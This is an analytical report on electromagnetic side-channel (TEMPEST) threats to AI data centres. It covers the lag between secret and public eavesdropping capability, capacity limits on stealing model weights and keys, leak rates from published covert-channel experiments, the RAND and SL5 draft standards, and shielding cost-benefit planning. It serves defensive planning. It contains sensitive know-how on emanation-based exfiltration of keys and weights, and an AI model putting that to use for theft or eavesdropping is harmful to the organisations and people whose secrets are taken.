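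The American government did not hold its lead in emanations throughout the 42 years between Bell's wartime discovery and van Eck's publication. The Congressional Research Service memorandum released by Senator Wyden's office describes the knowledge as "largely dormant" after the war, and the CIA had to rediscover the effect in 1951, a loss that is less likely when a result has been published.

The gap was much shorter for computer screens. Boak wrote in 1981 that NSA's testers could reproduce a screen from hundreds of yards away, and van Eck published four years later. NSA could probably do this somewhat earlier, so the gap was at least four years. For retro-reflectors, the known gap is about six years, from the NSA product sheets of 2008 to the copies hobbyists built in 2014. The hobbyists had the leaked sheets to work from, so the gap would presumably have been longer without the leak.

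These cases probably understate the typical lead, just as the known disclosure lags understate the true delay, because the sample excludes techniques the public hasn't discovered. Still, the cases don't support a standard lead of several decades. Apart from the interrupted case, the known leads range from about two to sixteen years.

Today's AI chips are only a few years old, so no service can have studied them for decades. But a service would bring old skills to them, such as building sensitive receivers and pulling faint signals out of noise. The public techniques are also improving quickly. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, describes an earlier attack on a similar small computer that needed about 15 million recordings over ten days. Horvath and colleagues needed a few hundred thousand at most for a typical weight. A service a few years ahead of public research might have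 made another gain of that size, so defenders would be unwise to treat the public ranges as safe distances.

### Limits that apply to everyone

Secret collection is subject to the same physical limits as public experiments. In open space, the radio power that reaches an antenna falls with the square of its distance from the source, so moving the antenna from 1 metre to 100 metres away cuts the power by a factor of 10,000. Walls reduce it further. A larger antenna recovers some of the loss, but the need to hide it limits its size.

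Magnetic fields close to a machine fade even faster with distance. *Turning GPU into an FM Radio* (Xiao, Feng and Han, 2026) describes a program that made a GPU's supply current rise and fall in a code. A magnetic sensor could read the code with the computer inside a metal cage that blocks radio, but only from 35 centimetres or less. The program also altered the GPU's radio emissions, which the team read from 14 metres away, but a metal cage would block those emissions.

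Every receiver also picks up noise. Part of it comes from the warmth of the surroundings and has a power of k × T × B, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and B is the width of the frequency band in hertz. At room temperature, this is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ watts in a 1-megahertz band. Cooling the receiver doesn't reduce the thermal noise coming from the target building. Other electronics usually add much more noise.

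Kuhn used this kind of reasoning in 2003 to propose a public limit on emissions, based on estimates of how signals weaken with distance and on published levels of radio noise. He also showed that an eavesdropper could read a cathode-ray screen from its glow on a wall, and calculated an upper bound on that risk from the random arrival of photons. Neither calculation required him to know what equipment any spy agency had.

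In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon combined signal, noise and bandwidth in one formula:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity, the greatest number of bits per second that anyone can receive reliably. B is again the bandwidth in hertz, S is the signal power at the receiver, and N is the noise power in the same band. The base-2 logarithm of a number, written log₂, is the power to which 2 must be raised to give that number, so log₂(8) is 3. This form of the formula assumes random noise spread evenly across the band. A better antenna or a quieter receiver can raise S/N, but no processing method, even a secret one, can exceed C.

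A hypothetical leak occupies a band of 1 megahertz, and its signal is seven times as strong as the noise at 1 metre. The capacity at that distance is 1,000,000 × log₂(8), or 3 million bits per second. At 100 metres, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to 0.0007 and the capacity falls to 1,000,000 × log₂(1.0007), or about 1,000 bits per second.

A terabyte of weights is 8 × 10¹² bits. At 1,000 bits per second, copying it takes 8 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 250 years. Copying a 256-bit encryption key takes about a quarter of a second. If the weights are encrypted, a spy needs only the key from the emanations, but still has to steal the encrypted file some other way.

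The table compares this example with some published rates. In the three rows with hidden software, malware had turned the machines into transmitters, so these rows show what a cooperating machine can send rather than what an untouched one leaks. In *TEMPEST-LoRa*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a video cable send signals that ordinary commercial receivers could pick up, and also collected earlier results. The last row is for *Reflecthernet*, in which Granier, Davy and colleagues (2026) built a retro-reflector into a network cable.

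| Leak | Distance | Bits per second | Time for 1 terabyte | Time for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU with hidden software (Xiao and colleagues) | 14 m | 133 | 1,900 years | 2 seconds |
| Invented example | 100 m | 1,000 | 250 years | 0.26 seconds |
| Video cable with hidden software (Sun and colleagues) | Probably about 40 m | 21,600 | 12 years | 0.01 seconds |
| Computer memory with hidden software (earlier work listed by Sun and colleagues) | Under 3 m | Up to 300,000 | 10 months | Under 0.001 seconds |
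| Implant in a network cable (Granier and colleagues) | 3 m | 100 million | 22 hours | Under 0.001 seconds |

The faster leaks all need a short distance, malware or an implant. Leaks from memory are slower over longer distances; another method in the same list reached up to 137 metres but carried at most 14 bits per second. The 22-hour estimate for the network cable assumes that the weights cross it unencrypted and at full speed.

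### What the example leaves out

The 250 years follow from an assumed rate of 1,000 bits per second, which is not a physical limit. A real leak may be much wider than 1 megahertz. Xiao and colleagues could detect the same network's activity across a band a thousand times as wide. If the signal were equally strong relative to the noise throughout such a band, the invented leak would carry about a million bits per second, and a terabyte would take three months. A stronger signal or a closer antenna would shorten the time further.

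Using several receivers can also increase the rate of collection. If 250 antennas each picked up a separate leak at 1,000 bits per second, they could collect a terabyte in about a year. If they all received the same faint signal, combining their outputs could still raise the capacity almost 250-fold, because capacity is nearly proportional to S/N for very weak signals. The benefit shrinks once the combined signal is as strong as the noise, and 250 antennas near a guarded building would be hard to hide.

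An eavesdropper may not need the whole terabyte, because many companies start from a model whose weights are public and train a small set of additional ones. If the additional weights took up 100 megabytes, receiving them at 1,000 bits per second would take about nine days. Weights stored at lower precision would take less time to receive. A model can also often tolerate small errors in its weights, whereas a key has to be exactly right. But an eavesdropper who is missing only 30 bits of a key, and knows which ones, can try all of the roughly one billion possibilities on an ordinary computer.

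These corrections all raise the estimated speed of theft, but a larger one lowers it. Capacity is the rate a sender could achieve with an ideal code, and a GPU in normal use is not encoding its weights for a receiver. It handles thousands of weights at once, and the eavesdropper receives their signals mixed together. In the test from a metre away, two million recordings yielded at most about 12 bits on the targeted weight (log₂ of 5,106 is 12.3), and the experimenters had supplied the neighbouring weights. The same recordings also contain information about other weights, so stealing a billion weights would not take a billion times as many recordings. Still, a machine that nobody has tampered with probably leaks its weights far more slowly than the capacity formula allows.

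## How AI security planners should reason from the record

A company that builds a data centre for advanced AI has to decide on shielding before construction begins. The usual argument for protection has five steps: states have collected emanations; they can do at least as much today as the record shows them doing in the past; the weights of the most advanced models are a top-priority target; the buildings that hold those weights leak emanations a spy could use; and companies should therefore build protection now.

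### The argument, premise by premise

The evidence that states have collected emanations is about as strong as any in the history of espionage. NSA took apart the bugged typewriters from Moscow, told other agencies in 1995 that it knew of countries exploiting emanations, and in 2010 listed the diplomatic missions it was targeting. But evidence this strong covers mainly American and Soviet collectors. A company worried about China has to reason from what Chinese engineers publish and what a large intelligence service would probably try.

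The record is a sound guide to the minimum general skills that states have today, such as building sensitive receivers. It is a weaker guide to what they can do against particular machines. An organisation can lose a skill, as the American government did between the Second World War and 1951. And knowing that a device read analogue monitor cables in 2008 is almost no help in judging what can be read from an AI accelerator, the type of chip that trains and runs large models. For accelerators, planners should treat the results of published experiments as the minimum that states can do.

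The case that weights are a top-priority target rests on their value. In a report on protecting weights, the American research organisation RAND (2024) explained that weights combine the results of all the expensive inputs (computing, data and research). It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimated that a thief with such weights could run the model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) likewise describes an unprecedented concentration of value in the data centres that train frontier models, and counts capable states among the likely attackers.

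These are good reasons to expect attempts at theft, but they are not evidence that any government has ordered one, let alone one that uses emanations. Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, described a study concluding that all the new American AI data centres were vulnerable. A data centre can be vulnerable without anyone trying to attack it, and the unredacted study circulated only inside the White House, so the public cannot tell whether the missing passages describe real operations. RAND reserves "top-priority" for the handful of operations that matter most to the most capable states, each of which can run more than a hundred ordinary ones a year. The premise therefore rests on a reasonable inference, which supports "target" better than "top-priority".

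The doubtful word in the fourth premise is "usable". All electronic equipment leaks, but the public experiments on AI hardware worked over a few metres at most unless hidden software helped, and none recovered the weights of a whole language model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) judged in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, their study of protecting the techniques and know-how behind AI models, that taking full weights through a side channel would be impractical because of their size. They thought it more feasible to take compact secrets, particularly the keys or credentials that protect a system. They gave no measurement, but their judgement agrees with the capacity calculation. The premise has fair support for keys and screens at short range and weak support for weights.

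Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. It also requires that a state would choose to collect emanations when it could bribe an engineer instead, and that shielding would improve security more than the same money spent elsewhere. The specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted consistently put human intelligence, meaning recruited, planted or talkative staff, ahead of every other threat.

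### Do data centres already hide their signals?

If the Congressional Research Service is right that masking, distance and hard walls already protect data centres, much of the shielding may be unnecessary. But the Service cited no measurements, so its claim needs testing.

Masking makes it harder to pick out one machine's signal among many. Suppose 1,000 identical machines stand at the same distance from an antenna and each radiates independently. The target's signal then has 1/999 of the combined power of the others. If the other signals behave like random noise, a 1-megahertz band could carry at most about 1,400 bits per second from the target. At that rate, capturing a terabyte of weights would take more than 170 years, but capturing a 256-bit key would take about a fifth of a second.

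The machines in an AI data centre may not be independent, however. In one common way of training a large model, many accelerators hold copies of the same weights and perform the same steps at nearly the same moment on different portions of the data. Their signals could then partly reinforce one another and make the broad pattern of the computation easier to detect from outside, though the different data would still blur the details. The Chinese team that recovered network designs from single graphics processors left machines with several processors for later work, so nobody outside classified research seems to know which effect is stronger.

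Masking does little for equipment that has few similar devices near it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for buildings that hold frontier models, calls for at least two encryption devices in series wherever a protected network leaves a building. These devices hold keys, there are only a few of them, and they sit at the edge of the site. The draft also allows the protected network to reach offices in places such as San Francisco, where researchers' screens might be a few metres from a neighbour's wall.

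Of the two protections the Congressional Research Service mentions, distance is more reliable than walls, but it depends on the site. A campus on its own land can keep strangers hundreds of metres away, while a company that rents part of a shared building may have another tenant next door. A concrete wall made little difference when the Chinese team read the design of a network from a graphics processor, and power cables can carry signals out through any wall. The Service's remark is therefore a reasonable starting assumption about weights in a large, isolated building, but a poor one about keys and offices.

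### How current plans fill the gaps

Planners cannot look up what states can do, so the main AI security documents rely on assumptions about an adversary's capabilities. For its highest category of operation, RAND assumed an effort comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and expertise years ahead of the public state of the art. Security Level 5 (SL5) is protection that could plausibly stop such operations.

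The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators, published version 0.1 of its draft standard in March 2026. The draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, takes its description of the adversary almost word for word from RAND, so the agreement between the two documents is not independent corroboration. The assumption that the adversary is "years ahead" of public research is a design choice, like building a bridge for a flood larger than any on record. It is sensible, since secret research has been about two to sixteen years ahead in the known cases. But it doesn't specify the distance, frequency or signal strength that a builder should design for.

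RAND included a method of attack if it found evidence that someone had used it in the real world. Without such evidence, it included a method if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts testified that there had been real cases with no public evidence. It applied this last test to a few advanced methods used by some states. The 32 experts it interviewed included six government national security specialists, so some of them may have seen classified files. Such testimony can add real knowledge to a public document, but a reader can't tell whether several witnesses knew of separate cases or had heard about the same one.

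The Task Force's draft bases its construction rules on the adversary it assumes. Protected areas, called Red Zones, must have radio shielding, filtered power and sound-resistant walls. They can't contain wireless equipment, or have windows unless a safety code requires them. Inside the Red Zones are Weight Enclaves, the isolated systems with direct access to the weights, and their racks must have their own shielding. The draft also calls for accelerators to receive weights in encrypted form and decrypt them only inside the chip, so that a spy who picked up the signal on a cable between chips would get only scrambled data. The chip still has to compute with unencrypted numbers, and the draft notes that the threat models of current commercial products exclude physical attacks.

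Two RAND reports from the summer of 2026 treat emanations very differently. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of protection for research secrets. They put radio shielding, radio monitoring and deliberate noise at level 4, which is meant to stop the routine operations of leading states, and add the building standards for American intelligence facilities at level 5. They therefore expect shielding to be needed against a $10 million operation as well as a $1 billion one.

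Some of the workshop's experts with a background in ordinary cybersecurity questioned whether such physical measures were necessary or worth the cost, while most of those from intelligence considered them essential. The intelligence veterans may know of secret cases, and they may also have a professional habit of buying protection by default. The workshop had only 20 participants, and just one listed radio attacks as a speciality, so the split is a reason to ask each side for its evidence rather than to count votes.

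RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 buildings for running finished models and concludes that companies could build them now with proven technologies. Its summary names strict partitioning, one-way data links and mathematically checked components but does not mention emanations, so planners should not take "proven technologies" as a finding about shielding.

American civilian guidance has the same gap. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the standards institute NIST, discusses side channels as a danger when several customers share hardware. It leaves the building and its physical infrastructure to a separate project.

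### A rule that points to missing numbers

The Task Force's draft requires countermeasures "per NSTISSAM TEMPEST/1-92", NSA's 1992 test manual. A company that tries to comply will soon have difficulty doing so.

The manual is a laboratory procedure for equipment, and by its own terms it does not apply to facilities. A company could use it to test whether a server passes, but not to work out how much shielding a hall full of servers needs. The pass limits are blacked out in the public copy, and the draft's reference leads to a copy on an unofficial website. Few AI companies could limit their building team to the cleared US citizens who are allowed to read the complete manual. A supplier could therefore claim to have followed the manual, and nobody at the company could check.

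The requirement for racks is easier to use. It cites an NSA specification for shielded enclosures, No. 94-106, which has a public copy. Without knowing anything about foreign spies, engineers can test an enclosure by putting a transmitter on one side and a receiver on the other, then measuring the loss in decibels. A loss of 60 decibels reduces the power by a factor of a million, as much as moving an antenna in open space from 1 metre to 1 kilometre away.

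It is still undecided how much reduction is enough. Thiergart and colleagues list as open questions the level of shielding for racks, the TEMPEST classification of the Red Zones, and whether certification of the building by a company's own security chief means much. US government rules for its own facilities start with a specialist's review of the site. The draft instead requires shielding for every Red Zone before any review, which risks repeating the blanket purchases that GAO criticised in 1986.

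The next version could avoid most of this by giving a figure in decibels, a public method for measuring it, and a separate instruction to ask a cleared specialist whether the figure is high enough. A company could then verify the first two itself and would know that it was trusting the specialist only on whether the figure is high enough.

### Three ways to plan under secrecy

The Task Force plans for the worst plausible capability. Its supporters can point out that the record shows only the minimum a collector can do, that a passive collector leaves nothing to find, and that a company cannot replace its walls within a week of learning of an attack. But it is hard to know where to stop, because if secrecy is a reason to assume more capability, it can justify any expense. Physics limits what a collector can pick up, but a company can work out that limit only if it knows how strongly its own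 equipment leaks.

Others would spend only where there is evidence of a threat, as the American commission of 1994 advised for sites inside the United States. This saves money for dangers known to be common and discourages buying equipment just because a rulebook lists it. But the commissioners could ask the intelligence agencies what they knew, and a company usually can't. A company following this rule would be waiting for evidence that has typically taken decades to reach the public, so the rule is riskier for a company than it was for the government.

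A third group wants governments to share more. Senator Wyden and Representative Brown have asked for this, and *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposes a framework for exchanging intelligence with the companies concerned. An agency could share information without publishing it, by briefing a few cleared employees or by inspecting a building and saying only whether the shielding is adequate. Officials might reply that each extra reader makes a leak more likely, and that the limits would help rival services as well as defenders. Asking is easy for a company, but the answer may be slow. John Young waited 17 months for parts of two documents, and the Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

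Much of the disagreement comes from confusing evidence of a threat with evidence of a vulnerability. A company will rarely learn that a foreign service is listening, but it can measure whether its own building emits signals that could be intercepted. It makes sense to plan for the worst in the few features that nobody can change later, such as the site and the structure, and to base most other decisions on measurements. Pressing governments for help is compatible with both approaches.

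### When shielding pays

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues leave each organisation to weigh the value of its secrets against the cost of protection. A simple calculation shows what that involves. Suppose, with invented figures, that shielding costs $50 million, a theft would cost $5 billion, and shielding halves the chance of theft by this route. If p is that chance over the life of an unshielded building, shielding saves 0.5 × p × $5 billion on average. It breaks even when

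p = $50 million ÷ (0.5 × $5 billion) = 2%

and pays if the chance is higher. Two percent is easier to judge in parts. If there is a 10 percent chance that the building leaks something usable, and a 20 percent chance that a state would then succeed in using it to steal the model, p is exactly 2 percent.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. If the theft would cost only $1 billion, the threshold rises to 10 percent. If half the thieves whom the shielding stops would succeed some other way, the benefit halves and the threshold becomes 4 percent. The threshold is also 4 percent if the company has only $50 million to spend and could instead use it to cut the chance of insider theft from 10 to 8 percent. That would save $100 million on average, and shielding saves as much only if p is at least 4 percent.

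A company may also be able to wait before deciding whether to shield a building. Suppose the building will last ten years and, if it leaks something usable, the 20 percent chance of theft is spread evenly, at two percentage points a year. After three years, measurements will show whether the leak is usable, and the company can then add shielding if it is. Adding it to a finished building costs $150 million and takes two years. Shielding for the remaining five years avoids $250 million in expected losses, for a net gain of $100 million. Shielding from the start would have cost $50 million and avoided $500 million in expected losses, for a net gain of $450 million.

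A middle course is to spend $5 million during construction on preparations such as stronger floors, spare space and cable entries grouped so that filters can go in later. If this reduces the later job to $60 million and one year, the company gets six shielded years, worth $300 million.

| Choice | Net result if the leak is usable | Net result if it is not | Best when p is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait, then retrofit if necessary | Gain of $100 million | No cost | Below about 0.7% |
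| Prepare, then retrofit if necessary | Gain of $235 million | Loss of $5 million | About 0.7% to 3.5% |
| Shield from the start | Gain of $450 million | Loss of $50 million | Above about 3.5% |

If preparations have made a later retrofit cheap and quick, full shielding at the outset is the best choice only if the chance of theft is at least 3.5 percent. Without those preparations, the threshold is 2.5 percent. If a retrofit is impossible, or if the company will never learn whether it leaks, waiting has no value and the threshold returns to 2 percent. The case for building now is therefore stronger when a retrofit would be slow and expensive.

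The actual costs are not public, but the people who write about AI data centres expect retrofits to be difficult. IAPS argues that security is simpler and cheaper when it is designed in from the start, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list shielding among the measures with long lead times. The Task Force wants a company to be able to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to, which rules out a two-year retrofit. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys protection that could be added to existing buildings, but it assumes that governments have agreed to limit AI development and that the data centre's operator may be trying to cheat. Stopping an operator who transmits on purpose is harder than hiding an accidental leak, so defences that can stop such an operator should be more than adequate against a passive listener.

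### Rules for planners

A plan should treat keys, screens and weights separately, because a spy needs very different amounts of each.

| Secret | What a spy needs | Most useful protection |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | A few hundred bits, plus the encrypted file from elsewhere | Shield the few devices that hold them, split each key among several devices, change keys often |
| Screens | One readable page | Keep sensitive work in inner rooms, away from outside walls and shared buildings |
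| Weights | Usually terabytes | Distance, encryption between chips, limits on every way out |

Shielding and frequent key changes work well together. In the earlier invented example, a leak could carry at most 1,000 bits per second to an antenna 100 metres away. Shielding of 60 decibels would reduce that to about 0.001 bits per second, so collecting a 256-bit key would take at least three days. A company that changed its keys every day would replace each one before a spy could collect it, but it would also have to re-encrypt its files, since an old key still opens an old copy. Splitting a key so that several devices are needed to use it would force the spy to read several leaks at once.

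Security plans that concentrate on model weights pay too little attention to screens. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that someone can steal a valuable research idea by glimpsing a screen or overhearing a short conversation. Eavesdropping on screens is also the best-documented form of emanation collection, and the engineers who have such ideas often work in ordinary offices.

For weights, planners can borrow a standard from the Task Force's draft, which requires a physical limit on how fast data can leave a Weight Enclave over the network, so that copying the weights would take too long even if every other defence failed. The draft doesn't specify the limit, but a company that wanted the theft of a terabyte to take a hundred years would set it at about 2,500 bits per second. If no emanation could carry data that fast to the nearest place a spy could stand, shielding would add little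 protection for the weights. This test should also cover hidden software that makes a chip transmit on purpose, which would bypass the network limit.

A company can measure its own leakage without secret knowledge, because its engineers can follow the procedure in the legible parts of NSA's manual. The engineers know the data and can stand next to the machine, so if they can't recover it at close range, an outsider across the road probably can't either. They should still allow for a state having a better receiver. If its equipment can work with signals 100 times weaker (20 decibels), it can read them from ten times as far away in open space. A company whose fence is 100 metres from the building should therefore make sure its own team cannot read anything at 10 metres. It should measure at the power cables as well as the walls, and repeat the measurements for each new type of chip.

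Radio monitoring around the site is worth having because it can reveal an implant that transmits or a beam aimed at a retro-reflector. But even if it detects nothing, someone may still be listening.

Planners should record the source of each assumption, its date and the equipment it concerns. "States can read screens from hundreds of yards" would carry the note "Boak, 1981, American tests of American equipment", so a reviewer could see that the evidence reveals little about accelerators. The entry for the assumed adversary should show that the Task Force took that adversary from RAND. This takes an afternoon and keeps planners from mistaking one old figure for several separate reasons to spend money.

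A company needs advice from someone with a security clearance on the questions that public sources cannot answer. Even if the adviser cannot reveal a limit or describe a case, they may be able to say whether a proposed figure is adequate or which part of the design to strengthen. The company should ask whether the advice rests on known attacks or only on the fact that equipment leaks. Cleared specialists have confused the two before, and the answer affects how much the advice should change the estimate of p.

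Finally, the plan should list the findings and events that would change it. More shielding would be justified if a public experiment recovered a data-centre chip's weights from outside the room, if an implant were found near an AI laboratory, or if a cleared adviser gave a warning. Less would be justified if repeated measurements found nothing usable at a tenth of the distance to the fence, or if the company decided to publish the model, because, as RAND notes, guarding particular copies of weights has no value once anyone can download them. The company should check this list before it pours the concrete, while changing the design is still cheap.
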